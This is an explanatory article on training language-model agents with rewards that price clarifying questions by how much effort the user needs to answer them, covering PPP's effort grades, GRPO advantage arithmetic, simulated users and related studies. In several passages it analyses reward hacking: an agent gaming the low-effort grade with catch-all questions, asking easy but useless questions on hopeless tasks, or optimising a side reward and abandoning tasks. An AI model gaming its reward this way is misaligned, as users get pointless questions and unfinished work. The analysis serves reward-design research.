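# Rewarding language-model agents for asking questions that are easy to answer

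## Clarifying questions, rewards and the price of asking

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file viewer, a search engine or a code runner. People often give agents incomplete requests, and an agent can ask the user a clarifying question to get the missing information. Some developers now train agents with a reward that depends on how much work the user must do to answer each question. The agent gains a small reward for a question the user can answer immediately and loses some reward for one that requires looking something up.

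Suppose a user types "The date filter on the reports page is broken." The agent has the code, but it does not know what the user did before the filter failed. It can ask which dates the user picked, investigate by reading the filter's code and running it on a range of dates until it fails, or guess by patching the most likely fault and reporting the job finished. A question takes some of the user's attention. Investigation takes computing time and may turn up a different fault from the one the user met. A guess avoids both, but if it is wrong, the user has to notice the error, work out what the agent changed and explain the problem again. Asking is a waste if the filter fails on every date, but it may save the agent a lot of investigation if only dates before 2000 fail.

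*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how much missing details matter, using bug reports from real software projects. Agents received either a precise prompt, which was the full report, or a vague prompt, from which a language model had removed most of the details. They then had to name the functions in the code that needed changing. Trained agents reached an F1 score of 64.50 out of 100 with the precise prompt, but 44.11 with the vague prompt and no way to ask questions. F1 rewards naming the right functions and penalizes both omissions and false alarms. Giving an untrained model a tool for asking the user questions brought no improvement, because the model used the tool badly. The tool helped only after training with PPP, the paper's method, which is named for its aims of productivity, proactivity and personalization.

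### How reinforcement learning trains the choice

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the finished attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. One complete attempt, including any questions and answers, is called a rollout. At each step in PPP, the model writes some reasoning and then calls either a tool for working on the task or a tool named `ask_user`, which returns the user's reply just as a search tool returns results. The reward applies to the whole rollout, so nobody has to mark which steps were good. The model learns to ask more often if rollouts with questions tend to score higher than rollouts without them.

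A reward of 0.6 means little by itself, since some tasks are easy and others nearly hopeless. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm on which PPP builds, therefore compares rollouts of the same prompt with one another. The agent produces a group of *G* rollouts for each prompt, eight in PPP, with rewards *R*₁ to *R*_G. In outline, the advantage of rollout *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

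Training raises the probability of the agent's own words in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. The algorithm leaves the user's replies out of this adjustment and limits how much a single update can change the model.

Suppose three of eight rollouts of the date-filter request succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. If the agent asked about dates in all three successful rollouts and in none of the others, asking becomes more likely on similar requests.

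If all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. Now suppose four of the eight successful rollouts contain a question, which carries a penalty of 0.1. The rewards are 1 and 0.9, the mean is 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the 0.1 penalty produces advantages about as large as those that separated success from failure in the earlier group. A small penalty meant only as a tie-breaker may therefore discourage questions more strongly than the designer intended.

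### The simulated user

Someone has to answer the agent's questions during training, and people are too slow and too expensive. PPP's training ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 64 and groups of eight, which makes about 100,000 rollouts if the batch size counts prompts. When Sun and colleagues later tested the finished agent with human participants, they paid 5 dollars a task. At that rate, human answers during training would have cost about half a million dollars. GRPO would also require the same person to respond to the same request eight times, each time as if it were the first.

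A second language model, the user simulator, plays the user instead. It is given the precise prompt, while the agent gets only the vague one. The model that writes the vague prompts keeps the original intent but replaces specific details with general ones. In the date-filter case, the precise prompt might state that the filter returns an empty page for any date before 2000. When the agent asks which dates fail, the simulator finds the answer in the precise prompt and gives it. PPP also has the simulator, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-Nano, grade each question as low, medium or high effort.

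The hidden text gives the designer a written record of what the user knows, which real conversations lack. Using it also assumes that the user knows exactly what the precise prompt contains. A real user may remember that a colleague updated the database last week, which no bug report mentions, or may have forgotten the date that caused the problem. An agent trained only with simulated users learns which questions are worth asking someone with exactly the knowledge in the prompt.

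### When a question pays

The basic rule for asking comes from decision theory. Let a solved task be worth 1 and a failed one 0. Write *p*₀ for the chance of success without asking, *p*₁ for the chance of success after asking, and *c* for the cost of the question in the same units. Asking yields *p*₁ − *c* on average and not asking yields *p*₀, so the agent should ask when

*p*₁ − *p*₀ > *c*.

Suppose an answer about dates would raise the chance of a correct fix from 0.4 to 0.7. If the penalty *c* for asking is 0.1, the question is worth asking, because the expected reward rises from 0.4 to 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A penalty of 0.5 would lower it to 0.2, and the break-even penalty is 0.3. The choice of *c* sets how much the user's time counts relative to finished work. At 0.1, ten questions count as much as one solved task.

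Asking is worth less when the user may not know the answer. If the user knows it only half the time, and a reply of "I don't know" leaves the agent where it was, the chance of success after asking is 0.55 and the expected gain falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The agent may also be able to investigate instead of asking. Suppose that reading the code would raise the chance of success to 0.65. After subtracting 0.02 for the compute used, investigating is worth 0.63, slightly more than the 0.6 from asking a user who knows the answer, once the 0.1 price of asking is subtracted. The gain from a question should therefore be measured against the best the agent could do unaided, which is often a good deal better than a bare guess.

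Training on a reward that includes *c* pushes an agent's behavior toward the rule, to the extent that the agent can tell from a request how much an answer would help. The agent doesn't need to do the arithmetic itself. If *c* is too high, the agent stops asking even when it lacks information it needs; if it is too low, the agent makes the user do work it could have done itself.

An agent's reward can include a task reward, which measures success, and a question reward, which depends on the questions it asks. A task reward alone sets *c* to zero, so a rollout that solves the problem unaided scores the same as one that solves it after five demanding questions. Any question with the slightest chance of helping is then worth asking, however long the user needs to answer it. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*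 that without a penalty for further steps, an agent "could ask clarifying questions forever", because each answer improves its chance of success. When Sun and colleagues removed the question reward from PPP, the agent did ask more and more questions that took the user real effort to answer.

To remedy this, Mukherjee and colleagues describe multiplying the quality of the final answer by γⁿ, where *n* is the number of questions and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, one question that raises expected quality from 0.4 to 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.63. The discount removes 0.07, but the agent still does better by asking. If the final answer is worthless, however, the reward is zero no matter how many questions the agent asked, so questions in a failed conversation carry no penalty. Subtracting a fixed amount per question avoids this problem and reflects the time the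 user loses whether or not the task succeeds.

Both schemes count questions but ignore their content. "Which year?" takes the user a few seconds to answer. "Please debug this module and tell me which line fails" may take an afternoon, but it is more useful to the agent because the reply would contain most of the solution. Suppose that asking about the year raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.55, and the debugging request raises it from 0.4 to 0.95. With a flat penalty of 0.1 per question, the net gain is 0.05 for the year and 0.45 for the debugging request, so training favors the debugging request. A flat penalty would have to exceed 0.55 to deter that request, and the agent would then never ask about the year either. With separate penalties of 0.02 for the year and 0.6 for the debugging request, asking about the year gains 0.13 and the debugging request loses 0.05. PPP uses separate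 penalties, one for each effort grade above low.

### Earlier work

The idea of judging a question by the value of its answer predates today's agents. In 2018 Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III ranked candidate clarifying questions by their expected value of information, which is the average usefulness of the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. Such a ranking identifies the best question on a list, but not whether that question is worth interrupting the user to ask. Later researchers trained models on simulated conversations. Mukherjee and colleagues describe two such methods that came before their own. Andukuri and colleagues trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring conversations, while Chen and colleagues generated alternative replies at each turn and trained the model to prefer the better one. Mukherjee's group objected that both methods use the reward only to separate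 good examples from bad and ignore its size, so they weighted each training conversation by its reward. CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, used simulated users in reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and editing tasks, and added a reward for engaging the user. Sun and colleagues credit it with improving collaboration with real people, but say that, like many other systems, it overlooked the effort of answering.

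### What developers tell their models about asking

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To prevent such errors, OpenAI instructs the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

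The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", and lists faithfulness to human intent first among the Spec's five core values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". On Mowshowitz's reading, the model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

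Under the new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should state its assumption or ask the user whenever something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is expensive (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Stating an assumption is a useful compromise, since the work continues and the user can still object. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI concedes in it that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

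The bill-paying example exposes a gap in the simple rule, which scores every failure as zero. Suppose the new bank details are genuine 97 times in 100, and that a question would raise the chance of a correct payment from 0.97 to 0.999. The gain is 0.029, which is less than a penalty of 0.1 for asking, so under the rule the agent should pay without asking. But sending money to a fraudster is much worse than leaving a task undone. If a correct payment scores 1 and a wrong one scores −20, the gain becomes 0.029 × 21, or about 0.61, and the agent should ask. A designer who wants an agent to follow guidance of this kind has to penalize bad guesses in the task reward as well as questions in the question reward.

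## Grading how hard a question is to answer

PPP penalizes some questions more than others, based on grades from a simulated user. The simulated user grades each question by comparing it with the precise prompt, so the grades depend a good deal on how much detail the vague prompt leaves out. Both the vague prompts and the grades come from an environment that Sun and colleagues call UserVille.

### How UserVille makes a request vague

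The model that writes the vague prompts may keep at most one key detail of the original and must be very concise. Requests from SWE-Bench, a collection of issues reported in open-source Python projects, shrink from 193.8 words on average to 11.4. Questions from BrowseComp, a set of research puzzles that require long web searches, shrink from 97.1 words to 17.8.

One puzzle is about an author who studied and worked in both Nepal and the United States. The precise prompt specifies that the company was in Nepal, that it employed the author as a biotechnologist as of January 2012, and that the author published an article with eight others in 2021 with funding from the National Institutes of Health. The vague prompt is "Which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal?" Many companies fit, but only one counts as correct. The agent cannot find out which author the user has in mind by searching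 more, so it makes sense to ask about the author's field or publications.

Cuts this deep make asking worthwhile on nearly every vague prompt, and the training data contained twelve vague prompts for every precise one. People who write real requests often leave out less. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed less information in their study of clarifying questions about software. They distinguished six kinds of information in a bug report: the error, the expected behavior, hints on how to write the fix, outside references, steps to reproduce the problem, and software versions. They had GPT-5 remove one to three of the kinds present, then read 50 of the rewritten reports to check that they still looked like something a developer might post. A coding agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs when it had the full reports and 23.7% when it had the reduced ones. The agent also has to notice what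 the user has already said, which is harder with these reports than with an eleven-word prompt.

### Three grades of effort

UserVille grades a question's difficulty as low if the precise prompt contains the answer. If it doesn't, the grade is medium when the user thinks about the question but refuses to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". The grade is high when the user would have to do extra work to find the answer, such as consulting documentation or exploring the code.

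Sun and colleagues gave the simulator more specific criteria for each kind of task. For bug reports, it separates questions that the report answers from those that require inspecting code or debugging. For research puzzles, it separates questions about the user's preferences or the scope of the request from questions about facts the agent should look up. Asking what field the author in Nepal worked in is therefore low-effort, while asking for the title of the 2021 article is high-effort.

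The paper includes one graded question with its context. In a short request, the user described a confusing error when removing a column from a `TimeSeries`, a table whose first column holds times. The error message was that "time" was expected as the first column but "time" was found. The agent spent more than a dozen turns trying to reproduce the error and failed. It then asked what sequence of operations had caused the error, and whether the user had been removing the time column or another one. The simulator replied that the user had created a table with time and flux columns, marked both as required, and then removed flux. The simulator graded the question as low effort to answer, and the agent then wrote a correct fix.

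The table below shows a shortened form of that question alongside three invented ones. It is based on the assumption that the full report doesn't mention earlier releases of the software or tables with more columns.

| Question | Where the answer is | Grade | Likely work for a real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which operations led to the error? | In the full report | Low | Recall a few lines of code and type them out |
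| Did the same steps work in the previous release? | Not in the report, and the user doesn't know | Medium | A few seconds to say so |
| Which condition fails in the code that checks the columns? | In the library's source code | High | Perhaps an hour of reading |
| Does the error also appear with three required columns? | Nowhere until someone tries it | High | About a minute, if the program is still open |

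When Sun and colleagues evaluate an agent, they grade each conversation by its hardest question. A conversation with five low-effort questions is graded low, but adding one medium-effort question raises the grade to medium. If the agent receives a vague prompt, asks nothing and gets the task wrong, they grade the conversation as high effort, because the user has to find the mistake and correct it. Without this rule, an agent could earn a perfect effort record by never asking anything.

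### What the grades measure

The grades don't track how long a question takes to answer, although their labels suggest three amounts of work. A user can say "I don't know" about an earlier release in a few seconds, which is faster than typing out the steps that led to the error, yet the question about the release gets the worse grade. The medium grade marks questions that take the user's attention and get no information in return. Such questions are wasteful and worth discouraging, but they don't require moderate work. Questions that do, such as a request to run one more test, get the same high grade as those that require an afternoon of debugging.

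Whether a question is medium or high effort depends on the user as well as the question. In both cases the answer lies outside the precise prompt. A patient user might look for it, which makes the question high effort, while a busy one refuses, which makes it medium. The criterion about code inspection is enough to grade the clearest cases, but in the rest the simulator has to predict what a person would do. That prediction can change the penalty fivefold, since PPP's penalty is 0.1 for a medium question and 0.5 for a high one.

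A low grade is accurate for a user who has the whole precise prompt in mind and can produce any part of it without effort. This is fairly plausible for the research puzzles, since somebody who wonders about an author in Nepal presumably remembers a few things about that author. It is less plausible for bug reports. People who write a 194-word report often have the program open and copy in its error messages and version numbers. Someone who types eleven words may never have looked at those messages and would have to run the program again to supply them, whereas the simulator can paste them at once. The grade also doesn't account for the length of the answer. The precise prompt contains the answers to both "Which column did you remove?" and "Please tell me everything you know about this", so an agent could game the low grade by asking questions like the second.

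UserVille's users also differ in what they are willing to answer. Each has one of twenty preferences. Sun and colleagues used twelve in training and kept eight for testing. An "amateur" user replies "I don't know" to technical questions, and another user answers only multiple-choice ones. The published definitions don't settle which grade applies when the agent asks the amateur, in technical language, for something that the precise prompt contains. The location of the answer suggests a low grade, but the refusal suggests a medium one.

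Measured effort also depends on which model simulates the user. Sun and colleagues tested one finished agent on the same bug reports with five simulators. The share of conversations that stayed at low effort was 75.6% with GPT-5-Nano and 89.5% with the larger GPT-5, a difference of about fourteen points with no change to the agent. Grading alone may not account for the gap, because the two models may also have given different answers.

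### Pricing the help in the answer

Instead of estimating the user's work, a designer can charge for the help the agent receives. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, did this for a simulated robot that gets an instruction such as "Find a laptop" in a building with several laptops. The robot can question an oracle, a program that knows which laptop is the right one and where it is. A question about the target's appearance costs 0.182, one about the room or region 0.162, one about the route 0.240, and a request to confirm that an object in view is the target 0.103. A failed search scores zero. A successful one scores

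exp(−total price of the questions asked).

A successful search therefore scores 1 with no questions, 0.79 with one route question, 0.90 with one confirmation, and 0.66 with four confirmations.

Zhao and colleagues derived the difficulty scores from texts that people had written for earlier navigation research. They took 3,677 records from each of five collections, 18,385 in all. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, marked which of 17 kinds of clue each record contained, rated the importance of each clue from 0 to 1, and rated how much it would reduce uncertainty about the target (a little, moderately or a lot). For each kind of clue, they combined three numbers: its average importance, the share of mentions rated as reducing uncertainty a lot, and the share of records in which it ranked first. They then averaged the results within each type of question and rescaled them to get the difficulty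 scores.

Averaging hides large differences within a type. The model rated 90.4% of the clues about the target's identity as likely to reduce uncertainty a lot, but only 12.9% of the clues about color. Both belong to the appearance type, so the robot incurs the same penalty of 0.182 whether it learns that the laptop is gray or gets a description that singles it out.

Zhao and colleagues set larger penalties for more helpful answers because they want to measure how well the robot finds things by itself. Without penalties, it could raise its success rate by asking for directions at every corner. A navigation agent called GTA asked 8.25 questions per search when it could ask freely, and it reached the right object in 26.7% of searches. When the researchers showed it the penalties and its remaining question budget, it asked 3.44 questions per search and succeeded almost as often, in 26.0% of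 searches. Its weighted score, which subtracts the penalties for questions, rose from 6.4 to 15.9.

The researchers used these prices for scoring and in the agent's instructions, and nobody trained on them. In a reward meant to save the user work, they would conflict with the rule that a question is worth asking when its benefit exceeds its cost, because the most useful questions have the highest prices even when they are trivial to answer. Somebody at home can say "down the hall, on the left" about as quickly as "yes, that's the one". Asking the user to debug a module would help the agent a lot and take the user a lot of work, but in the `TimeSeries` case an easy question gave the agent what it needed to fix the bug.

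### Whether the user could answer at all

Vijayvargiya and colleagues grade whether a typical user could answer a question, which is simpler than grading how hard it is to answer. GPT-5 compares the question with the shortened bug report and with the full one. The question is answerable if the information it asks for is missing from the short report but present in the full one, unanswerable if it appears in neither, and redundant if the short report already contains it. The full report stands in for what the user knows, though the researchers acknowledge that a real user may know less or more.

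An answerable question corresponds roughly to a low grade in UserVille, and an unanswerable one to medium or high. UserVille has no separate grade for redundant questions. The precise prompt normally covers whatever the vague one mentions, so a question the user has already answered can be graded low effort. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had the same problem with their own labels. If a report says that a build fails with exit code 1, the agent can ask which exit code the build returns, and the full report is sure to contain the answer. Their training reward therefore checks for redundancy before it gives any credit for answerability.

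Ease of answering is also a poor guide to usefulness. Anybody can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the answer gives the agent little guidance. The answer to "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" might be useful, but few people who report bugs could give it. To study questions between these extremes, the researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened reports, then compared the answerable ones with the unanswerable ones. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to an error), rather than the order in which internal components run. They also asked for exact values, as in "Which Python version?", whereas unanswerable questions asked for a judgment, such as which version would be optimal.

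Some questions take a lot of work even when the user can answer them. The study's examples of good practice include asking the user to run a test suite and share the output, or to supply a ten-line script that reproduces the problem. UserVille's simulator would have to grade both requests as high effort unless the precise prompt already contained the result. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also criticize a GPT-5 nano question that a user could have answered, because it asked for the build commands, the build files and any custom scripts all at once.

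They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions for a separate coding agent. Its reward is the average of four scores: the share of questions that are not redundant, the share that are not generic or repetitive, the share that are answerable, and the importance of the information they ask for. On 250 shortened reports, the coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's questions, and 35.6% with GPT-5's, which is three fewer bugs than with CLARITI's. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per report, while CLARITI asked 3.0.

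When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, the success rate fell by twelve points to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions hurt the coding agent by cluttering its context with useless exchanges. The figures fit that explanation only loosely, because the answerable share of CLARITI's questions fell only from 0.373 to 0.341. An earlier version of the model, trained only to imitate example questions, had a slightly higher share, 0.382, but the coding agent succeeded just 24.2% of the time with it. That version asked 1.5 questions per report, about half as many as CLARITI. Answerable questions are clearly not enough if they are too few or concern the wrong things.

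### The value of a question and the effort of reading it

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, combine several of these considerations in one number, which they call user-attention cost. A language-model judge gives each question a readability score *r* from 0 to 20 and a value score *v* from 0 to 10. The question then costs

1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10).

The 1 is a fixed penalty for interrupting. The second term accounts for the effort of reading the question, and the third penalizes questions that were not worth asking. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 gets a total penalty of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. The total ranges from 1 for a perfect question to 3 for the worst possible one.

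The judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply. For readability, it considers whether the message makes clear what the agent needs and why, asks for only one thing, avoids jargon the user would have to decode, makes any requested action concrete, and is short. A question has high value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent's tools cannot retrieve it, the task depends on it, and the user can supply it. For example, asking a shopper for a size they haven't stated scores well, but asking for a price shown on the product page scores badly because the agent could look it up.

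Zhang and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, against two annotators on 80 pairs of questions for each score. It agreed with them 90% of the time on both scores, about as often as they agreed with each other. Grok-4.6, a model from another company, was given the same instructions and agreed with the annotators on value only 76.9% of the time. The researchers had refined those instructions while working with GPT-5.6-Sol, so the result does not show that Grok is a worse judge in general. A designer who switches to a different grader should still check the new one against human annotators.

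The researchers used the attention cost to measure the effect of limiting how many questions agents may ask. Eight models worked on airline, retail, telecom and shopping tasks, with simulated customers who revealed details only when asked. The limit applied to optional questions, not to exchanges that company policy requires, such as identity checks. Limits of one, two and three questions per task cut the attention cost by 73%, 52% and 36% compared with unlimited asking, and lowered the task reward by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points out of 100. The agents kept 86% to 94% of their reward, but they could have earned much of it without asking anything. They kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the part that came from asking. Just telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by 16%. Under the same limits, having an agent also check each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier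 answers cut the attention cost by another 13%.

### Which questions tire people

These reductions in attention cost matter only if the measure corresponds to something people feel. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair came from the same task and the same model, either GPT-6-Astra or GPT-5.4. In 60 pairs, one agent could ask only once and the other had no limit, so the numbers of questions differed. In the other 60, both agents asked equally often, but one reviewed its questions before asking them. The conversations in these pairs also had to differ by at least 0.5 in attention cost, and neither could be more than one and a half times as long as the other.

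The annotators had not taken part in validating the judge. After two practice rounds, each rated all 120 pairs independently, without seeing the models' names, the cost scores or any explicit statement of the outcome. The conversation with the higher cost score came first in half the pairs. For each pair, they chose which conversation was more tiring overall and then which had the more burdensome questions, with "same" allowed for either. They gave identical answers on question burden for 99 of the 120 pairs and on overall tiredness for 95. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70 for question burden and 0.60 for overall tiredness.

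The following table shows how often each measure picked the same conversation as the annotators, excluding answers of "same". Random guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Question burden | Overall tiredness |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs with different numbers of questions** | | |
| Number of questions | 90.8% | 62.5% |
| **Pairs with equal numbers of questions** | | |
| Full attention cost | 71.7% | 75.0% |
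| Judged value alone | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Reading effort alone | 62.7% | 57.3% |
| Number of words in the questions | 49.6% | 56.7% |

Annotators nearly always judged the conversation with more questions to have the greater question burden, as expected, since their instructions told them to consider how often the agent asked. The number of questions was much less useful for predicting which conversation was more tiring overall. Its accuracy was 62.5%, with a 95% interval from 52.5% to 72.5%, so it may be only slightly better than chance. One likely reason is that optional questions are only part of a customer-service conversation. Across all eight models, a limit of one optional question reduced the average from 2.84 to 0.84 per conversation, but the customer still had three or four exchanges that policy required.

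When the counts were equal, the judged value of the questions alone matched 73.6% of the judgments of overall tiredness. Adding reading effort raised this only to 75.0% (95% interval 64.5% to 84.9%). The result for overall tiredness is more convincing than the one for question burden, because the instructions for judging tiredness did not mention any part of the cost formula. The instructions for question burden asked annotators to consider how readable and how justified the questions were, so some agreement with the formula was built in.

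The word count of the questions predicted both judgments about as well as chance, and the annotators picked the longer conversation as the more tiring one only 37.5% of the time. The researchers had excluded pairs with very different lengths, though, so a very long conversation may still be tiring because of its length alone.

The comparison was also a weak test of reading effort. In the equal-count pairs, the two conversations typically differed by 0.70 cost units for value but only 0.10 for reading effort. A difference that small would be hard to detect even if people minded it. The sample consisted of two people reading transcripts of simulated customers, and their impressions may differ from those of someone who has to answer the questions during a working day.

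### Effort without value

Reading effort also differs from the effort that PPP's simulator grades. A request to debug a module can be short and clear and still take all afternoon. Nobody in the burden study had to look anything up, so the study provides no evidence that this kind of work is harmless, and grading it is still useful.

The study does suggest that people mind questions the agent had no need to ask, and a grade for effort alone cannot identify them. Suppose the full `TimeSeries` report names the user's operating system, and the bug is the same on every system. A question about the operating system takes two seconds to answer, so it gets a low grade for effort. Zhang and colleagues' judge should give the question a value near zero, because the task does not depend on the answer.

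UserVille's other two grades capture part of a question's value, despite their names. A medium grade marks a question that the user cannot or will not answer. A high grade covers many questions that the agent could settle by reading the code, including the one about the failing condition in the column check, but it also covers necessary questions that take effort to answer. If a customer's internet connection has failed, for example, the agent may need to know which lights on the router are blinking after a restart. The customer has to walk to another room and wait a few minutes, and no tool can supply the answer instead. This question should get both a high effort grade and a high value score, and an agent trained on the effort grade alone may learn not to ask it.

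A designer could have the grader estimate how many minutes the answer takes and separately record whether the question is useful. To judge usefulness, the grader would note whether the user has already given the answer, whether the agent could find it unaided, and whether it would change what the agent does next. This would distinguish the operating-system question, which is quick to answer but pointless, from the router question, which takes longer but is necessary.

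## Turning effort grades into a reward

PPP converts each effort grade into a number. A medium-effort question subtracts 0.1 from the reward and a high-effort one subtracts 0.5. If all the questions in a rollout are low-effort, the rollout earns a single bonus of 0.05, however many there are. These amounts make up the question reward, which Sun and colleagues add to two other terms:

*R* = task reward + question reward + preference reward.

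The preference reward depends on whether the agent asked in the way this user likes. It adds 0.05 if the agent complied fully and subtracts a penalty for violations, with the size of the penalty depending on the preference.

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, one high-effort question carries a penalty of 0.5, the same as five medium-effort questions. Sun and colleagues chose the penalties by experiment, "to balance questioning behavior and prevent reward hacking". Reward hacking means raising the score in ways the designer did not intend.

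PPP clips each rollout's total reward to the range from 0 to 1 before computing advantages, so 1.05 becomes 1 and −0.3 becomes 0. This is separate from GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Clipping keeps unusual totals from dominating a group, but it also erases some of the distinctions the question reward was meant to create.

### A group of eight rollouts

Suppose PPP produces eight rollouts for the request about the broken date filter. Five fix the bug and three don't. The user has no preferences, so the preference reward is zero. Suppose also that a rollout without questions earns no bonus. The advantages below use the population standard deviation, as in the earlier examples.

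| Rollout | Total | After clipping | Advantage with clipping | Advantage without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one low-effort question (two rollouts) | 1.05 | 1 | +1.21 | +1.22 |
| Success, no questions | 1.00 | 1 | +1.21 | +1.12 |
| Success, one high-effort question | 0.50 | 0.5 | +0.13 | +0.17 |
| Success, two high-effort questions | 0 | 0 | −0.94 | −0.79 |
| Failure, three medium-effort questions | −0.30 | 0 | −0.94 | −1.36 |
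| Failure, no questions (two rollouts) | 0 | 0 | −0.94 | −0.79 |

The success with two high-effort questions scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 even without clipping, the same as a silent failure. GRPO applies the advantage to the whole rollout, so training discourages the steps that led to the correct fix as well as the two questions.

Clipping removes the penalty for the three medium-effort questions. The user said "I don't know" three times and got no benefit, yet the rollout scores the same as one with no questions. On tasks the agent always fails, training therefore doesn't discourage medium- or high-effort questions. Clipping also removes the bonus from the two successful rollouts with an easy question, so they score the same as the successful rollout with no questions.

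The published formula clips the individual reward but computes the mean and standard deviation from the unclipped rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts succeed, four with an easy question and four without questions. Every clipped reward is 1, but the unclipped rewards have a mean of 1.025 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so all eight correct rollouts get an advantage of −1. If all eight have an unclipped reward of 1.05, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. An implementation that followed the formula exactly would fail in the cases the training is supposed to produce, so Sun and colleagues probably clip first and compute both statistics from the clipped rewards, as in the table.

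### Keeping successes ahead of failures

A success that took high-effort questions and a silent failure get the same reward, and whether that is a mistake depends on the questions. If each one takes an afternoon to answer, a user might reasonably prefer to fix the bug alone. But PPP also gives the high-effort grade to a one-minute test that no tool could run for the agent, and running two such tests is little work for a working filter. The silent failure also makes work for the user, who still has to find and undo a bad patch.

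Some reward designs rule out such ties. *Tev* (2026) trains agents on long tasks with an extra reward for partial progress, weighted at 0.25. Any rollout that passes earns 1.25, more than any rollout that fails. A question reward can also keep every success above every failure if it lowers the value of a success but never to zero. The exponential score that Zhao and colleagues used for robot searches does this. With PPP's penalties in the exponent, a success would be worth 0.61 after one high-effort question, 0.37 after two and 0.22 after three, while failures would stay at zero.

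Another option is to compare rollouts on each reward separately. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO loses information by adding rewards together before comparing rollouts. In a group of two rollouts with two rewards of 0 or 1 each, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the better rollout met one goal in the first group and both in the second. GDPO computes an advantage for each reward within the group, adds these advantages, and then rescales the sums across the batch.

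In the group of eight, this would restore the penalty for the three medium-effort questions, but dividing the question reward by its own standard deviation would also make it as influential as the task reward, whatever amounts the designer chose. With equal weights, and before the rescaling across the batch, the success with two high-effort questions gets −1.47, which is lower than the −0.69 for a failure with no questions. If the question advantage has a weight of 0.25, the same success gets +0.21 and the same failure −1.14. Every success then ranks above every failure, and rollouts with worse questions rank lower among the successes and among the failures.

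Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call tools correctly and in the right format, and it scored higher on both with GDPO than with GRPO. They also tried a simpler fix, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. The model trained this way matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to converge on the format reward. None of these rewards concerned questions, so the weight of 0.25 is only an illustration. A designer would have to find a suitable value by experiment.

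### A bonus that mostly matters on failed tasks

Clipping caps the total reward, so a fully successful rollout gains nothing from asking easy questions, while a failed one keeps the full 0.05 bonus. A rollout that earns partial credit, such as 0.6 for naming some of the right functions, also keeps the bonus. But with all-or-nothing scoring and no preferences, PPP's bonus for easy questions raises the reward only when the task fails.

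Even a bonus of 0.05 can do harm when all eight rollouts fail. If just one of them contains an easy question, the rewards are one 0.05 and seven zeros, and the advantages are +2.65 for that rollout and −0.38 for each of the others. The advantages would be the same if one rollout had solved the task and the other seven had failed without asking a question. Lowering the bonus to 0.005 would not change them, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks in proportion.

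Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves this for groups in which every rollout fails. Wang also trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator, with a small reward for correctly predicting what they would observe next. Whether this reward had a weight of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the agents ended up succeeding on at most 1% of tasks. Typically, they became almost perfect at prediction and stopped completing tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as agents trained without the prediction reward.

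PPP's bonus is less dangerous than Wang's prediction reward. Wang's agents received that reward at every step, and it kept varying between steps for a long time. PPP gives its bonus once per rollout, so the bonus stops having any effect within a group once all the failed rollouts contain only easy questions. A milder problem is that the agent could still learn to ask an easy but useless question, such as which operating system the user has, whenever a task looks hopeless.

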